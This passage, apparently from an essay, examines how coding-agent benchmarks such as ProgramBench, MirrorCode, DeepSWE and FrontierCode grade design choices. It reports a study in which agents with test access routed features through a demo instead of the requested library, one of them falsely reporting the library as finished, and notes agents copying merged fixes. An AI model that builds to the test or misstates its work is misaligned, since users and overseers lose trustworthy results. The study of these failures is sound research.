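A better experiment could start with SlopCodeBench's first stages, where programs can differ in architecture. Researchers would collect many independent solutions, repair their bugs, and compare their outputs on a large set of new inputs until they found no differences. One agent would then add the same feature to every program, several times each. If the agent consistently did better with some programs than others, the programs' structure would be the most likely reason. The researchers should also try several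 features, because a design that makes it easy to add a language to `code_search` could make it harder to add automatic fixes.

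## Grading through the command line or browser: ProgramBench, MirrorCode and an Angular table

SlopCodeBench leaves internal names open by testing only the finished program, and other benchmarks apply the same idea to much larger software. Suppose the `reports` library comes with a command-line program. A test can run the program and compare the text it prints:

```
$ reports export sales.json --format csv
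city,sales
Oslo,3
```

The method, the separate function and the exporter class can all produce this output, so all three designs pass, and so would a version in another programming language. The agent doesn't need to be told the name `export_csv`. The test still depends on the command `export`, the option `--format` and the layout of the output, so the agent needs some way to learn those.

For a web application, the test can operate a browser. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025), an early example, used freelance jobs from the expense-tracking company Expensify and graded the agents' code with scripts that click through the app like a user. Such a script has to find the right button or text field, but it doesn't call the functions behind them.

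ProgramBench and MirrorCode give the agent a working program to copy, so it can learn which commands and output the tests expect.

### ProgramBench: a program to run but not read

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks made from open-source command-line programs. The programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines of code. The agent gets the compiled program, which it can run but not read, along with the usage documentation and any sample files it couldn't make itself, such as images. It must write source code in any language and a script that builds the program, within six hours and 1,000 steps and without internet access.

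Another agent, which can read the original source code, writes the hidden tests. It runs the original program on many inputs and records the printed text, exit codes (numbers that signal success or failure), new files and other results. It keeps adding tests to reach code that the earlier ones missed, and the median task has 770 tests. Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original program fails or that a dummy program passes. Across 100 projects, the generated tests ran 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests. A test can run a line without checking its result, but a badly incomplete copy is unlikely to pass all these tests.

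When the paper came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Within a week, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved one task at two settings. It wrote the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other, which is good evidence that the tests don't dictate the internal design. Some later scores are hard to interpret. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 had a "fallback rate" of 100% on ProgramBench, which means Anthropic's safeguards passed the work to a weaker model every time.

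Yang and colleagues call ProgramBench "a test of software design, not just implementation alone". The agent has to choose the language, files, functions and data structures, but the score doesn't depend on how well it chooses, so it can put a whole program in one file without losing credit. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Some of the difference must come from missing features, since these solutions could fail up to a quarter of the tests.

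The agent also doesn't choose the design that users see. The original developers decided whether to write `--format csv` or add a separate `export-csv` command, and the agent's copy has to match. ProgramBench discloses more about this design than any interface contract, because the agent can run the original program to check details that no written description would include.

### Can the agent find everything the tests check?

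*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an online essay, argues that some of the tested behaviour is practically undiscoverable. In its extreme example, a program works normally until it receives one secret string. An agent could run that program thousands of times without trying the string.

The essay also gives a real case from seqtk, a program for processing genetic sequences. The hidden tests use two subcommands, one of them `kfreq`, that the agent's documentation doesn't mention. According to the essay, the agent that wrote the tests knew this.

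Yang and colleagues anticipate this objection in the ProgramBench paper, replying that an agent can discover any expected behaviour by running the same command as the test. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a flag or subcommand missing from the program's documentation. Their reply assumes that the agent knows which command to run, which the essay disputes. If the essay is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case, though one case doesn't establish that the problem is common.

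The objection matters most for the share of tasks solved. In a suite of 770 tests, one test of undiscoverable behaviour makes a full solution impossible except by luck or memory, but lowers the share of tests passed by only 0.13 percentage points. The objection is a weaker explanation for why agents so rarely reached 95%, because more than 5% of a task's tests would have to depend on undiscoverable behaviour. That might be true of seqtk, where whole subcommands are undocumented, but it seems unlikely for most programs.

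In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2*, John Yang recalled that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. Agents later solved most of SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's audit found that many of the tasks they kept failing were unfair. This history gives some support to both sides.

The company Vetto audited the released tasks and then built 50 new ones in the same format. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that AI judges and human reviewers check each new task for fairness, leaks and poor tests. Vetto also removes duplicate tests so that one mistake doesn't count several times.

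### MirrorCode: exact output, with examples

MirrorCode comes from the research group Epoch AI and the evaluator METR. It has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and bioinformatics tools. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but not its source code. Epoch AI also provides example tests and a tool that scores the agent's code on them. On average, about a third of the tests stay hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the examples in a table.

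| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 200 | 25 |
| Programming language | The agent chooses | The task specifies |
| Tests available to the agent | None | About two thirds |
| What the tests compare | Printed text, exit codes and files | All printed text, including errors, exactly |
| Requirement for a solved task | Every test passes | Every test passes |
| Claude Opus 4.7's initial result | 0% | 56% |

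Opus 4.7 had the best score at launch, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed on the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes one of the larger successes, a copy of the bioinformatics toolkit gotree. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, and Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests but didn't strictly solve the task, because they failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates.

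Several differences could explain why Opus 4.7 did so much better here than on ProgramBench. The programs are different, and Epoch AI gives agents far larger budgets. Opus 4.7 spent an average of only $3.81 per ProgramBench task. But time and step limits rarely stopped it or the other models, because agents submitted voluntarily in 98.1% of ProgramBench runs. They apparently thought they had finished, or didn't expect to improve the program further. A MirrorCode agent can run the examples, see that some fail and keep working. The examples also show it behaviour it might never have thought to try, which partly answers the complaint about seqtk. Researchers would have to test agents on the same programs with and without the examples to find out how much the examples contribute.

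Agents may also benefit from having memorized the code, because both benchmarks use public programs. Epoch AI screened the models for signs of memorization. Agents reproduced several programs for which it found no signs and failed on others for which it did, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the results.

### Output can be as arbitrary as a name

Under MirrorCode's rules, a test fails if an error message differs by even one character. If the original program prints "error: report has no columns", a copy that prints "Cannot export an empty report" fails, although users might prefer its message. The original wording was an arbitrary choice, like the name `export_csv`.

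Comparing error messages exactly is fair when the agent is copying an existing program, because the agent can trigger the error and read the message. With a new feature, the agent has no existing implementation to run, so either the task description must state the exact wording or the tests must accept any reasonable message. Stating the wording creates another interface contract, for commands and text. Zero2Repo's contracts already include command-line entry points for this reason.

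Requiring exact output can even restrict the code inside the program. Computers round most decimal fractions, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, but `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6. If the original `reports` program adds a column from top to bottom and prints every digit, a copy that adds the numbers in another order can fail the test. Yang and colleagues looked for tests that depend on such details and found none, though they identified five ProgramBench tasks where the problem could plausibly arise.

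### An Angular table that passes without its library

A program can also behave correctly while leaving out something the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this with a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original table uses React, a framework for building web pages. Two agents had to rebuild it in Angular, another such framework, as a library for other developers. The instructions specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" and explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo.

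The grader had 222 browser tests that sort columns, select rows, change column widths and so on. A browser can't open a library directly, so the tests need a demo application that displays the table. They find each example in the demo by a fixed identifier, so even these tests require the agent or the researchers to match some names.

The two agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same CLI running GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not the test code. The prompt included an instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition was the same as the second, but without this instruction and some of the other guidance.

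Ma and colleagues then inspected the delivered code to see where the table's selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation were implemented. The last column below counts the runs in which the demo implemented at least one of these itself instead of using the library.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Runs that bypassed or omitted library parts |
|---|---|---|---|
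| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Can run them, with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Can run them, with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Can run them, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Can run them, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They had checked their work with unit tests that didn't cover how the table responds to a user. With the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, and the exception was a GPT-5.5 run that never used them. But in seven of those 11 runs, part of the working table was in the demo, where other developers couldn't reuse it. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library, although its final report listed "standalone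 table primitives" among the finished work.

In some of these runs, the library contained its own code for sorting or resizing, but the demo never called it. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library functions and rerunning the tests. They disabled the resizing code in a GPT-5.5 library and a Claude library, from runs that had both passed all 222 tests. All 29 resizing tests still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, but 12 failed in the Claude run, where the demo used the library.

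The study covered only one component and two models, with three runs per condition, so it can't establish how often agents do this. It does show that code can get a perfect score on these tests when the library is missing. "Reusable" describes where the code is located and who can call it, and browser tests can't check either. They also can't check whether two exporters share code or whether database access is kept in one module.

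In a standard benchmark the agent can't run the hidden tests, so it has less opportunity to build a demo around them. But a library and a demo that behave the same way would still get the same score. Although MirrorCode agents can run many of the tests, their task asks only for a command-line program, so the user still gets everything they requested if code moves from one file to another.

### Where an outer test fits

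Output-only grading works best for software that people or other programs use only from outside, such as command-line tools, most web applications and network services. A test of a network service can send a request and check the reply. The service's web addresses and data fields still have to be fixed, but its customers need those details anyway. The method applies less widely inside an existing project, although tests can check a new feature's behaviour through entry points that already exist.

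*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) applies the method to 17 web products that agents build through 241 feature requests on Replit, a platform where people create software by instructing an agent. An AI agent then tests the finished products in a browser, following 544 test plans. Because the grader is a language model rather than a fixed script, it can in principle recognize a button labelled either "Export" or "Download", so the task needn't specify the label. However, the grader may make mistakes.

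The three strongest of the nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The second figure is lower because a build must pass every plan for its product, and a product has 32 plans on average. If failures were independent, a model with a 98% chance of passing each plan would pass all 32 about 52% of the time. Across three releases of one model family, the success rate on the public products rose from 3% to 53%.

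For a library, as in Zero2Repo's task based on Click, testing through the outermost interface doesn't remove the naming problem, because that interface consists of function signatures. Ma and colleagues encountered this when they graded the six runs without test access. None of the agents had built a demo, so the researchers wrote a separate adapter for each library to fit the names and structure its agent had chosen.

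Another possibility is to have a second agent use whatever interface the first one designs. Snorkel AI lists LibraryDesignBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with a pass rate of 48.9%. An agent using a library can read its documentation and adapt to `to_csv` or `export_csv`, as a developer would. The benchmark therefore tests the choice of interface too, although a capable user agent may work around a confusing interface that would frustrate people.

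## DeepSWE: short prompts and tests written for behaviour

DeepSWE grades new features in existing repositories with tests meant to let different designs pass, which is the main advantage of browser and command-line tests. Datacurve, a company that makes training data for coding models, released it in May 2026. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five languages. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an outside index, classifies 106 of the tasks as feature requests.

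SWE-bench Pro takes its tests from changes that developers had already merged, whereas DeepSWE's contributors write the request, a reference solution and the hidden tests for the benchmark. Many of these contributors maintain the projects they write tasks for, according to Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) in the conference talk *DeepSWE*. They never submit the finished feature to the project, so no public pull request contains the answer. The median task has 38 new hidden tests, and the project's existing tests must still pass.

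*When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters*, an essay on the benchmark, describes how Datacurve tries to keep these tests from favouring one design. Reviewers check that each set of tests accepts several ways of building the feature. Agents then attempt the task, a language model flags results that the tests may have misjudged, and a person corrects the tests. The final grading uses only code.

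### Half the prompt, five times the code

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) gives the average prompt lengths in the table below, and *When the Ruler Is Wrong* gives the sizes of the reference solutions.

| Average | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4,614 characters | 2,158 characters |
| Reference solution | 120 lines in 5 files | 668 lines in 7 files |
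| Prompt characters per line of solution | 38 | 3 |

Shi explained the shorter prompts by comparing them to how someone gives a junior engineer a hard task, stating the goal without supplying a to-do list with exact function signatures.

The last row of the table exaggerates the difference in disclosure, because a signature is the same length whether its function has 10 lines or 500. The comparison also depends on what counts as the prompt. *RealSWE* reported much shorter task descriptions for SWE-bench Pro, probably because it left out some text that Datacurve counted, such as the separate requirements and interface. DeepSWE's prompts are still about 50% longer than the average real user request reported in *RealSWE*.

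### Where the names come from

A test that checks only behaviour still has to call the code it tests. The write-up of Shi's talk illustrates the approach with an invented function, `runHook`, which runs whatever function the caller gives it. One test passes it an ordinary function and another a function that takes a moment to finish, and both check that the function has run before `runHook` completes. The agent can implement `runHook` in any way, but the test file imports `runHook` from `hooks.js`, so the name and the file are fixed, as they are for `export_csv` in `reports/export.py`.

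Many DeepSWE tasks could avoid this problem because the project already has a suitable entry point. About a third of them, 34, involve interpreters, parsers and similar tools. Some of these add a feature to a programming language, such as list slices with a step, which pick out every second or third item. A test can run a short script through the existing interpreter and check the answer, so the agent needs to know the new syntax but not the name of any new function.

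In other tasks, the names come from published standards. One task concerns automatic replies to HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which web standards define, and another involves `$ref`, a keyword in the JSON Schema format for describing data. An agent may already know these names, and using them reveals nothing about how the reference solution works.

When neither source is available, the prompt has to supply the names. The prompt for a task from SuperJSON, a TypeScript library that converts JavaScript values to text and back, supplies several. The feature controls what happens to an error's stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the error. The prompt, which EvalScope's *DeepSWE* reproduces in part, specifies a new `errorStack` option in the library's existing constructor and lists the option's fields, including `maxStackLines`, `stripInternalFrames` and `redactPaths`. Users will have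 to type these names, so they belong to the public interface.

The prompt also specifies code that users would have little reason to call. A function named `normalizeErrorStackOptions` must return `undefined` if its input is not an object, and a signature elsewhere in the prompt has the return type `Processor | undefined`. These look like two internal steps, one that tidies the settings and one that builds the code to apply them. Another developer could check the settings inside the constructor, without a separate function. The prompt also points to the existing error code and to a mechanism called `allowedErrorProps`, so the agent doesn't have to infer any of this from the project's conventions.

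*When the Ruler Is Wrong* describes DeepSWE's prompts as covering only the desired behaviour, but this one covers more than that. It may be unusual, since at roughly 4,000 characters it is nearly twice as long as the average, and the shortest prompt in the set has 471. A scan like FeatureArc's, which compared the names in the tests with those in the specifications, would show how many of the 113 prompts disclose internal functions. Shi acknowledged that the prompts sometimes have to steer agents towards a particular method, because the agents might otherwise make no useful progress.

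### Datacurve's audit of both benchmarks

To compare the two sets of tests, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark. Ten model configurations each attempted every task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then read the record of each attempt and the finished code, and judged whether the code solved the task. Datacurve compared these verdicts with the test results.

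| Disagreement between tests and judge | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject code that the judge considers correct | 24% | 1.1% |
| Tests accept code that the judge considers wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Total | 33% | 1.4% |

In one of the rejected SWE-bench Pro attempts, the merged change had reworked a private helper called `parseRpmQfLine`, while the agent put the same logic directly where the program needed it. The hidden tests imported the helper by name, which wasn't in the prompt, so the code didn't compile. SWE-bench Verified's pylint task has the same fault, but SWE-bench Pro's prompts are supposed to list such names.

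*When the Ruler Is Wrong* describes the 24% as the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected. That can't be right if the total error rate is 33%, because the total would have to lie between the error rates for correct and wrong solutions. The figures add up only if each is a share of all attempts. In that case, the tests wrongly rejected about 216 attempts on SWE-bench Pro and 10 on DeepSWE, and they rejected at least 26% of the correct solutions on SWE-bench Pro.

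These figures are less precise than a sample of 900 attempts suggests. A single bad test can reject all 30 attempts at a task, so as few as eight tasks could account for the 216 rejections. Some agents also copied the merged fix from the project's history, which the judge flagged in more than 12% of the attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Copied code has the same identifiers as the maintainers' code, so copying may have hidden some false negatives.

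The judge's accuracy is the larger uncertainty, since nobody independently checked its verdicts. According to the write-up of Shi's talk, Datacurve's later technical report describes the results as disagreement between tests and judge, which is not the same as a true error rate. Datacurve used the same judge for both benchmarks, so a judge that was too lenient would have inflated both false negative rates. But while building DeepSWE, Datacurve had already used a language model to find results that the tests might have misjudged, and then corrected the tests. That step should remove real faults, but it should also bring the tests closer to what a language model considers correct, which would lower DeepSWE's disagreement rate whether or not the model is right.

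OpenAI's later audit supports the result for SWE-bench Pro. It also found many of the benchmark's public tasks broken, although it counted tasks rather than attempts. The 1.1% for DeepSWE comes from Datacurve, which built the benchmark and has a commercial interest in its success. Datacurve has published the judge's labels and the agents' records, so other researchers can check them. Its description of competing benchmarks also calls for some caution. Its website calls SWE-bench Pro's tasks "single-file changes", but Deng and colleagues report that the average reference solution covers four files.

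### Four reference solutions that failed their own tests

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside audit five days after the release, Kim (2026) ran all 113 reference solutions against their own hidden tests. All of them failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a component that the grading software needs. After Kim installed it, 109 passed. The other four, for tasks from LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub, failed again when Kim reran each one alone.

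Kim didn't establish the cause, which could be a faulty task, an unreliable test, or a change in outside software the project depends on. Four bad tasks could move a score by at most 3.5 percentage points. The finding is still awkward for a benchmark promoted for its careful tests, since the check took under an hour and cost less than a dollar.

This audit doesn't test DeepSWE's central claim, because a reference solution can pass tests that every other design would fail. Datacurve's own audit comes closer to testing it, since it used solutions that agents had written.

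Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), released in June, removed unreliable tests and fixed problems with changing dependencies in some tasks. These problems match two of the causes Kim had suggested, though Datacurve's summary doesn't identify the affected tasks. The update also moved grading to a clean container that receives only the agent's committed changes. GPT-5.5's best score fell from 70% to 67%, and most other results moved by a few points. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, so the grading setup can affect one model more than another.

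Claude Fable 5 led the updated DeepSWE ranking with 70%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the tasks in the original version, although it scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro. Shorter prompts alone can't explain Haiku's lower score on DeepSWE, because the features are also several times larger and models can't have memorised the solutions.

Many of the failures did not involve guessing an interface. Shi reported that Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in roughly two thirds of the attempts his team examined. For example, a model asked to support both synchronous and asynchronous calls might implement only the synchronous ones. Because the prompt stated both requirements, this is a failure to follow instructions rather than a poor design decision.

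### How much can a task leave unsaid?

DeepSWE's prompts are shorter but are still meant to state everything the tests check. An informal experiment with git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, suggests that this rule has its own drawback.

A benchmark auditor had GPT-5 mini write a minimal clone of git. The program passed a simple set of tests, but closer inspection found four problems. Two violated written instructions about the `checkout` and `diff` commands, and better tests could catch those. Another was a defensible design choice. The last was more serious, because the program let users commit and modify files outside the repository's folder, and the instructions didn't forbid it. If a user committed `../notes.txt`, a file in the folder above, switching to an older version of the project could overwrite that file, which the user may not expect git to touch.

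By the usual standards, a hidden test that checks for writes outside the repository would be overly strict if the prompt didn't state the rule. Stating it is the obvious fix, but an agent that reads "do not write outside the repository" no longer has to notice the danger. The auditor argues that if benchmark designers do this for every edge case, the task ends up measuring instruction following and coding skill. Users don't list every hazard in advance, so agents could improve on such benchmarks without improving as much at real work.

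The auditor then ran GPT-5.2-codex on the same task a few times. It did better than GPT-5 mini on average, but its code still allowed files outside the repository in 75% of the runs. That is probably three runs out of four, and both models are now old, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents make this mistake. It does show that a model can do better on the tests and still miss a safeguard that nobody wrote down.

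The auditor concludes that benchmarks should leave out some requirements, especially those that would be obvious to a human developer. This is a good argument for omitting the rule about files outside the repository, because real git refuses to add them and a request for a clone of git already implies the rule. Most developers would also agree on the right behaviour once they thought of the case, and a test can check it through ordinary commands.

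The argument doesn't extend to names, because developers who think carefully about CSV export will still disagree about whether to call it `to_csv` or `export_csv`. An agent that isn't given the name can match it only through luck or memory, so the test doesn't measure judgement the way a test for an obvious safeguard does. In practice, reviewers also disagree about which safeguards are obvious and which are optional, so designers would need several developers to agree on an unstated requirement before testing it. They could also report those tests separately, much as SlopCodeBench separates the functions its specifications describe from the edge cases an agent must infer.

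### Giving details only on request

A reply to the auditor proposed a compromise in which a second model acts as a manager. The agent gets an ordinary short request, while the manager gets the full list of required details and answers the agent's questions only if the list covers them. The score could also depend on how many questions the agent needed. The reply noted two difficulties with this scheme. The manager might reveal too much, and it's hard to decide whether a long message counts as one question or several.

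This arrangement suits the git example well. An agent that asks whether users may commit files outside the repository has already noticed the danger, so answering the question weakens the benchmark very little, while an agent that doesn't think to ask gets no warning.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask a client agent that knows the full requirements as many questions as it likes, then must build the software without further help. A supervisor agent reviews every reply before the coding agent sees it, partly to stop the client from revealing more than the coding agent asked for.

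Li and colleagues ran two models under three conditions. A task counts as solved only if the software passes all its tests.

| What the agent gets | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

When they could ask questions, GPT-5.6 Luna closed 62% of the performance gap between incomplete and complete requirements, and GLM-5.3 Flash closed 52%. With 100 tasks per condition, these differences are far too large to be noise. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested with questions, solving 67% of the tasks, but it may have had an advantage because it had helped write the requirements, tests and reference solutions.

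The tests seem reasonably fair to different designs. For every task, Li and colleagues wrote a second program that behaved like the reference solution, and it passed all the tests. A deliberately faulty version of each program failed. Even the agents with complete requirements failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so knowing what to build was only part of the difficulty.

The very low scores without questions are harder to interpret. The tests depend on how the program is started, what input it accepts and what output it produces. Li and colleagues fixed these details in advance, and the agent has to get some of them from the client. An agent that can't ask may fail because it misunderstood the client's business, or because its program works but starts with a different command from the one the tests use. The experiment withholds both kinds of information together, as the SWE-bench Pro experiment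 did.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the agents had understood the answers. After the questions ended, a separate copy of each agent took a quiz on the requirements, and nothing from the quiz reached the copy that wrote the code. Depending on the model, the quizzed copy gave wrong answers for 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. For 6.1–7.8% of all requirements, the agent explained the rule correctly but its code failed the tests. So most of the drop in performance, compared with giving agents the complete requirements, probably comes from questions they didn't ask or asked too vaguely.

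An agent could respond by asking about everything. SWE-Clar sets no limit on questions, and its instructions tell the agent to clarify how the tests will run its program, so the agent already knows part of what to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied agents that could question a simulated user once, before they started coding. Beyond a certain point, more questions took more of the user's time and often didn't improve the results or made them worse, because the extra answers added irrelevant material. A score that penalizes each question would discourage excessive questions, but it would also penalize an agent for asking about arbitrary details it can't learn any other way.

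Supplying details on request therefore requires the agent to notice what's missing, which a full specification doesn't, but the agent still can't choose the interface. If the agent proposes the command `reports export --format csv` but the tests run `reports csv`, a real customer would probably accept either. The client in SWE-Clar has to correct the agent, because Li and colleagues fixed the tests before the conversation began. The client could say "you choose" only if somebody were willing to adapt the tests afterwards.

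## FrontierCode: changing the tests to fit the agent's code

FrontierCode is a benchmark that adapts its tests after the agent has finished. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the benchmark's task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. An agent with less guidance will more often choose its own names, and fixed tests would then reject good code over what Lu, Pan and colleagues call "superficial differences like function names or error wording".

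FrontierCode avoids interface leakage with a tool called mutagent. After the agent submits its code, a language model edits the tests or the submission so that the tests can call the code. The tests then run as usual. The task description therefore doesn't have to reveal any names, and the agent can choose a design the test's author never thought of. Lu and colleagues use mutagent for complex tasks and ordinary hidden tests for the rest.

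### An adapter for the CSV exporter

The hidden test for the `reports` library imports `export_csv` from `reports/export.py`. Suppose an agent has built the exporter class instead, in a file called `reports/exporters.py`. Normally the import would fail. To prevent that, the language model could add one small file to the copy of the project used for grading:

```python
# reports/export.py, added only for grading
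from reports.exporters import CsvExporter

def export_csv(report):
    return CsvExporter().write(report)
```

The test's call now reaches the agent's class, so the last line of the test can check the CSV. If another agent had written a method instead, the adapter would return `report.to_csv()`. If `write` saved a file instead of returning text, the adapter would need a few more lines to read the file. Rewriting the import and the call inside the test would have the same effect as the adapter.

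All three designs can now pass. Ma and colleagues wrote adapters like this by hand for six Angular libraries, which is too slow for a benchmark that tests dozens of models. A language model can write them quickly enough, but the grade then depends partly on adapter code that has just been generated.

### How an adapter can change the grade

Suppose the agent's exporter omits the newline at the end of the file. The adapter could add it, and the test would pass. A spreadsheet opens the file either way, but if a user joins two exported files, the last row of one will run into the header of the next. The model has to decide whether the missing newline is a fault, which the test was supposed to determine. A worse adapter might rebuild the output with Python's `csv` module and so add the missing quotation marks around "Oslo, Norway". The risk of repairing faults in this way is greatest when the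 model edits the submitted code, because an edit that connects the code to a test can look much like a bug fix.

An adapter can also make correct code fail. For example, the agent's exporter might not write the last row until the caller runs `close()`. If the adapter doesn't call `close()`, the test receives incomplete CSV, and the failure looks like the agent's mistake.

The same submission could also pass in one grading run and fail in another, because a language model can write a different adapter each time. Lu and colleagues describe the tests as deterministic, which may well be true once the adapter exists.

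Some designs have no function that an adapter can connect to the test. In SWE-bench Verified's pylint task, the tests call `get_annotation` directly, but an agent that reads type hints inside the code that draws the diagrams may have no separate function for this. The model adapting the tests would then have to drop the test, rewrite it to check the finished diagram, or write the missing function itself, in which case the test would grade the model's code instead of the agent's. Adapters work best when the designs do the same job but differ in how users call them.

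Lu and colleagues report that tasks go through several checks before release. The task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the grading is too rigid. An experienced lead and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and researchers solve a random subset of tasks.

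| Risk | Most relevant reported safeguard | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter repairs a real fault | Attempts to pass with wrong solutions | How many known faults still fail after adaptation |
| The adapter breaks sound code | A valid alternative solution | How many correct submissions fail after adaptation |
| Results vary between runs | Scores averaged over five attempts | Repeated adaptation of the same submission |
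| The designs are too different | A preference for tests of behaviour | How the grader treats tests it can't connect |

The announcement doesn't report any of the evidence in the last column, or how many tasks use adaptation. The checks before release are useful, but they cover only a few solutions per task, while the model has to adapt the tests to every new submission. Averaging five attempts doesn't isolate the variation caused by adaptation, because the agent also writes different code each time. A simple control would be to insert known bugs into working submissions, adapt the tests to each version several times, and count how many bugs the tests still catch. Cognition could also forbid adapters from calculating anything and let them only rename, reorder or convert what passes through them.

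### An older method from programming courses

Teachers encountered a similar problem years earlier. *Running students' software tests against each others' code* (Edwards, Shams and colleagues, 2012) describes an attempt to run every student's tests on every other student's program. In Java, a test file doesn't compile if it refers to a method that the program lacks, so a single call to a student's own helper function could prevent all of that student's tests from running.

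Edwards and colleagues automatically rewrote the compiled tests to use reflection, a Java feature that looks up classes and methods by name while the program runs. If a method is missing, only the tests that need it then fail. They applied this to 147 student programs and ran 240,158 individual tests.

Reflection doesn't translate names, so a test that calls `export_csv` still fails if the program names that function `to_csv`. But it keeps one missing name from blocking unrelated tests, and it needs no language model. In Python, moving each import into the test that uses it would have much the same effect. In the pylint task, the test that compares whole diagrams could then run even if the agent hadn't written `get_annotation`.

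In *Automated Assessment of Students' Testing Skills for Improving Correctness of Their Code*, Shams (2013) reports that 2,001 of 2,155 student tests for one assignment were valid when run on the instructor's solution. But when students had more freedom to design their programs, the method stopped working for many of their tests, which examined parts that existed only in the students' own designs. Shams couldn't evaluate those tests on altered versions of the instructor's solution. Mutagent can try to translate such tests, but the same problem remains if the other program has no matching part.

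### Why passing the tests wasn't enough

Even with a perfect adapter, the tests would check only behaviour. Cognition wanted to know whether a project's maintainers would merge the code, partly because METR had found that they often wouldn't.

In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. On average, 38% of the agent's attempts passed the tests that the human developers had written. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none could be merged without more work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests:

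| Problem | Changes with this problem, of the four that passed |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 |
| Wrong or missing core behaviour | 1 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a task. The sample is very small, the reviewers weren't the original developers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. The agent also got no feedback, although most human contributors revise their work after a review.

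In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without being told who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. This is much stronger evidence that tests miss things maintainers care about, though the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

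The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found valid work among the failures for only one task. This false-negative rate is low compared with the audits of SWE-bench Verified, though METR's sample is small and comes from only three projects.

### Scope limits, rubrics and the agent's own tests

FrontierCode therefore adds graders for the way the agent made the change. The maintainers who wrote the tasks spent more than 40 hours on each one, including turning their standards into a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. For CSV export, the graders could work like this:

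| Grader | How it works | A possible criterion for CSV export |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | Runs the project's build and style checks | The new code follows the formatting rules |
| Scope check | Limits the files, number of lines or part of a file that may change | The change leaves JSON export alone |
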